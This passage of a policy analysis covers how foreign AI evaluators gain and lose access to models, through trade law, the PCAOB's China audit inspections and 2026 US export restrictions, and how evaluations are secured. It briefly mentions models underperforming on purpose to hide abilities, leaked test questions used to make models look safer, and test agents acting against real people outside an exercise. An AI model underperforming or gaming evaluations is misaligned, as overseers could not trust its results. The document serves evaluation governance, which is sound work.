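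GATS Article VII lets two countries recognise each other's evaluators without recognising everyone else's. They must notify the WTO and give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join. The article covers licences and qualifications, so it helps an evaluator that needs permission to work more than one that wants a government to trust its results.

A government that loses on all these points can still invoke the security exception in Article XIV bis. The exception lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, which easily covers classified threat models. It also lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect those interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia considered similar wording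 in the treaty on goods and held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States rejects that view and says each member judges for itself. A citizens-only rule would almost certainly survive a challenge if it covered tests that use nuclear secrets, but would be much harder to defend on security grounds if it covered tests of whether a chatbot insults people.

The treaty's exclusion for governmental services may cover AISI's free testing, but it would not cover a notified body, which performs a public task but charges fees and competes for clients. Even if the treaty did apply to AISI, Irregular would gain little from it. The treaty has no full set of rules on subsidies, only a promise in Article XV to negotiate some, so Israel would struggle to argue that free British testing was unfair competition.

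All of this gives a foreign evaluator rather weak protection. Its government has to take up the case, which would last years, and the Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019. A losing government can therefore block the ruling by appealing, unless it has joined the alternative appeal system that some members set up. The treaty is probably most useful earlier, when officials are drafting a law and a trade ministry points out that a residence rule could cause trouble.

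### Products and source code

Article 6 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade deals more directly with the recognition of results. Members must accept test results from other countries "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. They must treat accreditation under international guidelines as an indication that a foreign laboratory is competent. The article also encourages members to negotiate recognition agreements and to let foreign bodies take part in their assessment procedures on equal terms with domestic ones.

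These duties are soft and apply only to goods. A medical device that contains AI is clearly a good, and da Fonseca Azevedo notes that governments have already notified AI measures to the committee that oversees the agreement. One open problem she identifies is whether AI as such fits the agreement's framework. A model that customers access over the internet looks more like a service, and if it is one, Article 6 does not help the laboratory that tested it.

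Some trade agreements also limit what a government may require a developer to disclose. Meltzer describes commitments not to demand source code as a condition of market access, with exceptions that allow regulation. Under Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), if software is owned by a person from one of the three countries, the other two may not require access to its source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling or using it. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

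Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, protects less. It covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure, and it does not mention algorithms. Companies can agree to disclose code in a commercial contract, and a government can require changes to code to make it comply with the law. Unlike USMCA, however, the article has no explicit exception for inspections, so a regulator that wanted to read the code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life.

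In practice these clauses are a limited obstacle to AI testing. They protect only foreign developers, so a Canadian company could invoke USMCA against an Illinois rule but Anthropic could not. The EU belongs to neither agreement, so the clauses do not limit the Commission's power to request source code under the AI Act. They also do not affect evaluators who only query a model, because those evaluators never see its code. Access to weights may fall outside the clauses too, because nobody writes weights as instructions, but no tribunal appears to have ruled on this.

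The clauses could cause trouble when a government delegates inspections to a private evaluator. Suppose Canada required every large model on its market to be audited annually by a private firm with access to the model's source code. OpenAI could object that the firm is not a "regulatory body" and that a yearly audit is not a "specific" inspection. Canada could avoid this objection by having its regulator order each examination and appoint the firm to carry it out, much as the Commission can appoint experts under Article 92.

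### How American inspectors got into China

The most demanding form of recognition is to trust an auditor's signature only after inspecting the auditor. The longest dispute over such inspections concerns the accounts of Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. These include foreign firms, and the board inspects in more than 50 jurisdictions (PCAOB, 2022). Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, and judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

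For years Chinese companies raised money in New York using audits that China refused to let American inspectors check. The Accountant attributes part of the problem to Chinese laws that require companies to keep records of business in China inside the country, and to state secrets laws that limit foreign access to audit papers. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales, which strengthened support in Congress for a tougher approach.

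The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, passed that December, put the pressure on the auditors' clients. If the PCAOB determined that a foreign government was preventing complete inspections, companies that used the affected auditors had to make extra disclosures. After three consecutive years, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban trading in their shares. The PCAOB determined that this was the case in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021. Roughly 200 companies were at risk (Rappler, 2023).

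On 26 August 2022, after more than a decade of negotiations, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It had set three conditions for complete access:

- It alone would choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its staff would see complete working papers, with nothing removed, and could keep the information they needed.
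- Its staff could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB then tested the agreement before accepting that it worked. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits, four each by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They chose audits of the kinds of client to which China had previously denied access, including large state-owned companies. They added audits after fieldwork began, and requested documents in two batches with separate deadlines to see whether they would be transferred. The South China Morning Post describes this as the first time China had let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction. Later that month, Congress kept up the pressure by cutting the law's three-year period to two years.

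Chinese officials still facilitated the interviews, passed on the documents and arranged for witnesses to appear. The PCAOB says that the officials withheld nothing and had no say in its choices, but this is its own account, and it was eager to announce a success.

In findings published in May 2023, inspectors reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and in three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. Thomson Reuters quotes the definition of such a deficiency as a failure to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for the auditor's work on the accounts or on controls over financial reporting. The accounts may still have been accurate, but the auditor had not done enough work to know.

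The figures are also a poor estimate of the firms' overall quality. KPMG Huazhen took part in 107 audits of companies under American rules that year, and inspectors reviewed fewer than 4% of them, chosen partly for their risk. In its inspection report, the PCAOB (2023) warns against comparing results between firms or years. The board's chair, Erica Williams, called the rates unacceptable but said they matched what inspectors had found on first visits elsewhere. This suggests that the poor results of these firms, which had worked for years without inspection, were not specific to China.

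Inspection led to enforcement. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records fines totaling $7.9 million against three China-based firms and four individuals in November 2023. In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a small Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

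By 2026 the agreement was still operating, but American officials trusted it less. Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators in February that new PCAOB members would examine whether access in China was robust, amid suspicions that China might be gaming the deal. The PCAOB had less money for this work because the SEC had cut its budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). In October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls this the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB. It also reports the American position that inspections there would meet the usual standard and that cooperation depends on continued full access. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits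 China for inspections* (2026) interprets the trip as an effort to sustain the agreement.

### What carries over to AI

After more than a decade of failed requests, China let US regulators inspect its audit firms when Chinese companies risked losing access to the American stock market. A government that wants to supervise foreign AI evaluators would need a comparable threat. It could, for example, refuse to accept reports from evaluators it cannot inspect, so that developers who use them lose access to its market. The EU or the United States could make this threat credibly, but Kenya or Singapore probably could not do so alone, because a developer might leave.

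The three conditions also suit AI evaluation. A supervisor of AI evaluators should be able to choose which evaluations to examine, see the complete logs, including those of abandoned runs, and question the people who did the testing. Evaluators often accept weaker terms in their own work. For instance, OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may interview, and an equivalent restriction on an inspector would fail the PCAOB's test of complete access. The practice of testing an access agreement with deliberately awkward requests before relying on it is easy to copy and would cost little.

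California may face a small version of the Chinese problem once foreign auditors join its register, because a London firm may well keep its required records in London. If some contained British classified material, American officials would probably not be allowed to read them, even if the two governments were on good terms.

The comparison with financial audit fails mainly because AI evaluation lacks settled standards. A PCAOB inspector can call an audit deficient because auditors have rules about how much evidence they need. An inspector of AI evaluators today could check that they ran the tests they reported, recorded the settings and disclosed their conflicts of interest, but could not say with the same authority that 12 runs were too few or that the tools were too weak. Early inspections should therefore concentrate on how evaluators control their own work. The PCAOB is considering a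 move in that direction for financial audits, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). There, the approach would supplement existing standards, but in AI evaluation it would have to substitute for them.

A foreign evaluation of an AI model can be easier to check than a foreign financial audit. An outsider cannot redo the audit of a Chinese bank without the bank's books, so American investors had no substitute for inspections of the auditor. But anyone can test a model whose weights are public, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen. If a foreign government doubted a Chinese evaluator's favorable report on such a model, it could download the model and repeat the tests, which would be far quicker than negotiating for access to the evaluator's files. If the weights are private, the doubting government has to ask the developer for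 access, and the developer's own government may have a say in whether to grant it.

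## Export controls and government decisions on foreign testers' access

The American government restricted foreign testers' access to AI models twice in 2026. In June it used export law to bar every foreign national from two Anthropic models, and in September it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. As far as the public record shows, each restriction ended within three weeks. But AISI had spent three years building its reputation on early access that no law guaranteed, and the restrictions showed British officials how quickly AISI could lose that access.

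### Exports, deemed exports and licences

The main American export controls on commercial technology are the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending any of these out of the United States is an export, but most exports need no permission.

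An exporter needs a licence if the item is on a control list for its destination, or if the rules restrict the buyer or the purpose. BIS can also impose a new licence requirement on a company by letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and that BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

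The deemed-export rule extends these controls to foreign nationals inside the United States, except permanent residents. It would therefore cover a British researcher at METR on a temporary visa, but not a British colleague with a green card.

The table applies the rules to a British evaluator without US residency. The last column gives the position the Commerce Department took in June 2026.

| What the evaluator receives | Usual reading | Reading in the June letter |
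|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model on American servers | Not an export | Export |
| A copy of a model's private weights | Export | Export |
| Source code, read at the developer's San Francisco office | Deemed export | Not addressed |
| The same code, read at the developer's London office | Export | Not addressed |
| Weights that anyone can download | Generally outside the rules | Not addressed |

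Exporting even a model's weights to Britain would probably not require a licence in ordinary times. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put private weights on the control list, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Export law therefore does not normally stop a British evaluator from reading a developer's files in London, but BIS can use it to stop her at very short notice.

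### Why remote use seemed to be exempt

Most foreign testing relied on the first row of the table. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines. BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity does not send the user any goods, software or technology. By the same logic, a tester in Tel Aviv who sends prompts to a model in California and reads the answers has not received the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the opinions remain on the BIS website and that companies have relied on them widely.

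Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 BIS distinguished between revealing a technology and merely giving someone potential access to it. The deemed-export rule requires a "release", and only revealing the technology counts as one. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

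Age weakens these precedents. In 2014 nobody could rent a program that could break into a well-defended network on its own, so BIS had little reason to ask whether a service could be as dangerous as the software used to provide it.

### The June directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to preview powerful models before anyone else outside the developer. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers from the American government, AISI and several private organisations had by then spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

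At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter's existence, and Bloomberg later published the text.

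The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated one that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read and repair some code, that it had exposed only minor, already known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Neither side has published enough detail for outsiders to settle the dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

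On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that these partners were more than 100 companies and some government agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

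### Which evaluators lost access in June

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that AISI was evaluating the systems when the directive cut off its access. This is plausible, since the letter made no exception for allied governments, but it rests on one outlet's account.

No published account appears to describe what happened to other foreign evaluators, or to foreign staff at American ones. The letter's terms covered all of them, including Irregular in Tel Aviv, Apollo in London, and a British researcher on a temporary visa at METR. They would also have covered a contract red-teamer in Nairobi who did not know which model she was testing. The National Law Review warned companies that a deemed export could occur even if a foreign contractor reached a controlled model only through an internal tool that passed requests to it. Evaluators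 use such tools constantly in automated tests, so an American evaluator would have had to check who could start a test or see its output, as well as who held a login.

Nationality probably made no difference in practice for the first two weeks, because the shutdown had cut off Americans too. It began to matter on 26 June, when a Briton employed by an exempted American company could use Mythos 5 but one employed by the British government's testing institute apparently could not. Anthropic described the approved partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which sounds more like electricity companies and banks than evaluators.

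### The legal objections

Mayer Brown identifies two grounds for the directive. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. This regulation is an odd basis for denying access to a civil servant in London. Mayer Brown says the second ground has a factual basis, given the models' reported ability to attack computer systems, but calls its use against every foreign person unprecedented.

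The more basic objection is that using a model remotely is not an export. The Commerce Department's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities this way, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules exempt object code even though people can sometimes extract source code from it. The argument also applies poorly to evaluators, because a developer can count their queries, and 12 runs on a cyber range are unlikely to be enough to train a rival model.

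Rozenshtein, a law professor who thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face, suggests that individual answers might also be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The June letter did not rely on this theory, since it restricted the models themselves. But the theory could cause evaluators more trouble than restrictions on the models, because cyber evaluators mostly ask for working attacks on unknown flaws, which ordinary customers rarely request. Their logs could therefore contain controlled technology even if their access to the model was lawful.

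Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion argues that the government exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and invokes a law that protects the flow of "informational materials" across borders.

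No ruling in the case appears to have become public by early December 2026. There may never be one, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and American courts usually decline to decide disputes that have ended. They sometimes make an exception when the government ended the disputed action voluntarily and could resume it, which fits this case fairly well.

AISI would have found it harder to bring such a claim, because it has no fees to lose and probably no contract to enforce. A foreign government would also be reluctant to sue an ally over a favour.

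Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items already under its rules. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Critics of the directive treat the bill as an admission that BIS lacks this power today. If it became law, foreign evaluators would lose their best legal argument but might gain a published rule with published exceptions.

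BIS has since claimed part of the power without waiting for the bill to pass. Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 15 November and that the rule took effect four days later. It mainly concerns data centres that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It does not cover access to models, so a tester in London can still send prompts to a model in California. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for the whole rule, because BIS had backed the bill, apparently because it thought the law needed changing.

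The chip rule can affect foreign evaluators that want their own servers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An evaluator in Singapore may therefore depend on a US licence to get the hardware it needs, for example, to test a large model whose weights are public.

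### AISI's loss and recovery of access

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that AISI did not get the model before release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have access either.

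Anthropic's reason for excluding AISI is less clear. It declined to comment on the exclusion but said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's account of the Financial Times report, cites an unnamed source as saying that some British officials suspected Washington had asked for the restriction. Nobody has confirmed that Washington did so.

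AISI still had models to test despite the exclusion. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, was available with its safeguards on, and OpenAI had given AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests in August, after agents in one of them acted against real people outside the exercise. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its evaluations. For much of September, then, AISI could not have run some of its most important tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had provided it.

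On 24 September Politico reported the broader request. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico's unnamed sources attributed it to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The claim rests on anonymous officials, but it is fairly credible because they came from both governments.

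The reversal is better documented on the British side. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' summary of an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the two governments had been working to retain AISI's access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction itself may have lasted longer.

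AISI's results on the Zero Energy range, published on 1 December, are the best public evidence that the reversal had a practical effect, since OpenAI gave AISI both Astra models without their safeguards. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic, because AISI has not yet published results on the range for other companies' models.

### The American reason and the replies

American officials wanted to make sure the models were secure before other countries received them. One told Politico that these were American companies and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A stronger argument for the delay is that a model that can find unknown flaws in common software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and American hospitals and power companies need time to patch their systems. AISI is a friendly tester, but it is part of a foreign state and works closely with the National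 Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Few governments would happily let another country's officials examine such a tool before their own officials had.

Testers can also cause damage. AISI most needs access to models without safeguards, which would also do the most harm if they leaked. Its August incident shows that even careful evaluators can lose control of a test. These risks support strict security conditions for all testers more than they support excluding foreign ones, since American developers also disclosed incidents in 2026.

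The British government answered that "these risks do not stop at national borders". A model released in San Francisco can be used to attack a British hospital the same afternoon, so Britain bears the risk whether or not it took part in the testing. The Jakarta Post reported that AI-assisted cyberattacks had recently hit a British government department, the Canadian government and the European Commission.

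Britain can also argue that early testing helps Americans. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers unreleased versions and data on its safeguards, then used their findings to improve its defences. To take invented numbers, suppose that American testers have an 80% chance of catching a flaw and British testers, working independently, have a 50% chance. The chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, against 20% for the Americans alone. The real gain is smaller if both teams use similar methods. But if AISI finds a flaw before release, the developer can fix it for American customers too.

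According to Minval Politika, the European Commission responded to the June directive by saying that security is a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners. The directive looks clumsy by that standard, because it cited a rule about countries such as China and Russia but treated Britain and France the same way. The Commerce Department could respond that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Paris. That worry is reasonable for a product on public sale, but much weaker for an allied institute whose staff the developer already knows.

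*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects to the secrecy of the June executive order, which selects models for government preview using a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which models qualify or why. The EU also gives its officials access to models, but under powers set out in a published law. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that volatile US decisions undercut global safety work. An unpredictable rule may be worse than a strict one for an evaluator that takes five months to build a test.

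If American agencies test first, the time left for AISI depends on how long their review takes. If a developer allows 20 business days for testing before a fixed release date and the American agencies take the first 15, AISI gets five. If they take all 20, AISI tests a product that is already on sale. The American policy and the British objection are compatible if the two governments test at the same time or the developer postpones the release. Otherwise, AISI can easily be left with no time to test before release.

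### Two permissions

A foreign evaluator with no legal right of access needs the developer to agree and the developer's government not to object. If the developer agrees 90% of the time, the government doesn't object 80% of the time, and the two decisions are independent, the evaluator gets access 72% of the time. Access is less likely for the most dangerous models, because governments are most likely to object to those, so an evaluator could test nine models out of ten and still miss the most dangerous one. In June, foreigners lost access to Anthropic's two newest and most capable models, while its older models stayed available to everyone.

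The two decisions are also not fully independent, because a developer that wants government contracts, or fears another letter, may withhold a model before any official asks. Mythos 5.1 could be an example. The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic acted on a request, out of caution or for some other reason, but the effect on testers in London is the same.

A legal right of access addresses refusals by developers but not restrictions by the US government. Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models to AISI, and the EU can already fine a developer that refuses the Commission access. But if a letter from the US government forbade what European law required, the developer would have to break one of the laws or leave one of the markets. That would give the EU some bargaining power in Washington, because American companies would complain about the lost sales. Britain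 would have less, because its market is smaller. The WTO's services treaty would help neither of them much, because it has a security exception.

The most direct remedy is a promise of access from the American government. A University of Surrey press release on the June events advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The letter of 26 June is a usable model because it exempted named organisations and their foreign staff. BIS could do the same in advance for AISI and other evaluators that meet agreed security conditions, so that a future emergency order would not automatically shut them out. BIS could still revoke the exemption, but it would have to decide specifically to exclude an ally's testers, whereas the June directive apparently excluded them along with everyone else.

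The October arrangement seems to fall short of that, as neither government has published a text that binds the United States. Asked how long it would last, Narayan told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". After the Mythos 5.1 report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He may be too pessimistic, since Washington quickly reversed both of its restrictions. But it did so by choice, and AISI had no legal means of forcing it to.

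## Protecting models, test sets and dangerous findings

A government or developer is more likely to admit a foreign tester that it trusts to keep secrets. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen them. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs to know something the other wants to hide. For example, a developer may want to watch what an evaluator does with its model, to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, but watching would also reveal the test questions.

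### What a leak would do

| Material | Whom a leak would harm | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous | No, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Versions with safeguards removed | Anyone a misuser targets | Partly: the developer can cut off remote access, but not reverse what someone has already done |
| Training and design secrets | The developer | No, but the secrets lose value as rivals catch up |
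| Private test questions | The evaluator, and everyone who relies on later scores | Mostly, by writing new questions, unless the old ones contain hazardous knowledge |
| Records of dangerous outputs | The public | Hardly at all for biology; partly for cyberattacks, by fixing the software |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Users of the affected model or software | Yes, once there is a fix, except for attacks that came first |

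The closest public example of a leak through outside testers is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the think tank RUSI, describes the case. None of the report's other examples is a leak by an evaluator. The nearest is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone. There is therefore little evidence that evaluators leak, but companies disclose so few incidents that this is only mildly reassuring.

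Design secrets lose value fairly quickly. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that estimate, a stolen method that halved the computing power a rival needed would give it about eight months of ordinary progress.

Leaked test questions can make a dangerous model look safer. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on half of 200 questions, including half of the 40 that leak. If the developer trains the model to refuse only those 40, the measured rate falls from 50% to 40%, although the model is no safer on anything else. This can happen by accident if a developer trains on logged queries without noticing where they came from. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the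 training of roughly half of 31 models.

Evaluators may have reason to hide even their test methods from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

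### Three levels of access

An evaluator with more access can leak more. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. They combine the three into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, with each higher level including everything in the one below.

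| Level | What the evaluator gets | Evidence it can obtain | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, including versions without safeguards; the model's written reasoning; an outline of its training and safeguards | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses; whether a poor answer reflects refusal or inability | Dangerous outputs, and how the safeguards work |
| AL2 | The probabilities behind each output; further training of the model on the evaluator's own data; descriptions of the developer's internal tests | More precise scores, and a better estimate of the most the model can do | Clues to the model's size and design; details of weak safeguards |
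| AL3 | The model's internal calculations; full access to its safety filters; a detailed breakdown of training data; full internal test reports | Hidden abilities that questions miss, including deliberate underperformance | Most design secrets, and possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model |

AL1, the lowest level, includes model versions without safeguards, so an evaluator at that level may hold very dangerous material. AL1 also requires at least 20 business days for testing, which is more than many evaluators have received.

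AL2 can make results much more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times will typically be off by four or five percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046), while one who can see the probabilities behind the answer can read off the 30% from a single query. The gain is smaller if the model reasons at length first, because its reasoning varies from run to run. Developers hesitate to share these probabilities because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal design.

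Charnock and colleagues think that developers could offer AL2 today. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried AL3's deepest methods on a closed model, so the case for those methods rests mostly on work with open-weight models. The researchers also interpret the levels as matching the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code does not specify what access each standard requires.

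One engagement can mix access levels. The code and training records that OpenAI promised Apollo resemble AL3 information, while querying intermediate versions of a model belongs to AL1. A developer that says it has given "AL2 access" should therefore say whether it means access to the model, information about it or both.

### What RUSI's taskforce found

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including developers and evaluators, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. The report covers only closed models and excludes access by government regulators, so it applies better to companies such as Irregular than to public bodies.

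The taskforce rated how much each type of access contributes to seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins, and access that stays open after the work ends. Permission to change a model's internals was the riskiest type. Ordinary queries and evaluation results were the least risky overall, but no type was free of risk. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts added risk at every level of access. This suggests developers should start with cheap measures, such as hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically, before they argue about access to weights.

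The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. At least one looks too low for biological testing. The taskforce rated evaluation data and results as a low contributor to "weaponisation", meaning real-world harm, but the record of a biological test might contain the answer an attacker wants.

The report proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. Some of these protect the developer but disadvantage the evaluator. If the developer reviews session logs and query patterns, its staff may see the test questions. If a contract requires the evaluator to destroy its data, nobody can check its work later. An auditor on California's register would need an exception to such a clause because it must keep records for ten years.

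In the longer term, Hurel and colleagues want common terms for levels of access, shared security practices, and pooled incident reports. They also want countries to make their rules compatible, so that evaluators working across borders do not face contradictory requirements. For example, one country might require an evaluator to report a dangerous finding to its government, while the developer's country forbids the evaluator from sharing it.

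### Protections and their costs

Testing on the developer's premises is the simplest way to stop weights and records from leaving. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer it for deep evaluations. However, they expect governments to resist foreign inspectors as an intrusion on sovereignty and a possible cover for espionage, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Working on site can also reduce rigour, because evaluators may have to use the developer's tools and leave their notes behind. It does little to protect the evaluator's secrets, because once a foreign tester loads secret questions onto the developer's computer, the developer can read them and a court in the developer's country could order it to produce them.

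In an isolated remote environment, the evaluator's code runs on the developer's servers and only permitted results come out. A correctly configured environment lets the evaluator study a model's internals without being able to copy its weights. The developer can also limit the connection speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. At 100 kilobits per second, which is still fast enough for written answers, it would take about two and a half years.

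The main drawback of an isolated environment is reduced flexibility. Red-teamers often change their approach during a test, and they may have to wait while the developer approves each new tool. A foreign evaluator also depends on a connection that the developer's government can order closed, as happened in June 2026.

A secure enclave is a computer, or part of one, that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep both sides' inputs private. They thought homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for large language models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Enclaves make an evaluation less rigorous because each side has to accept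 some things it cannot inspect.

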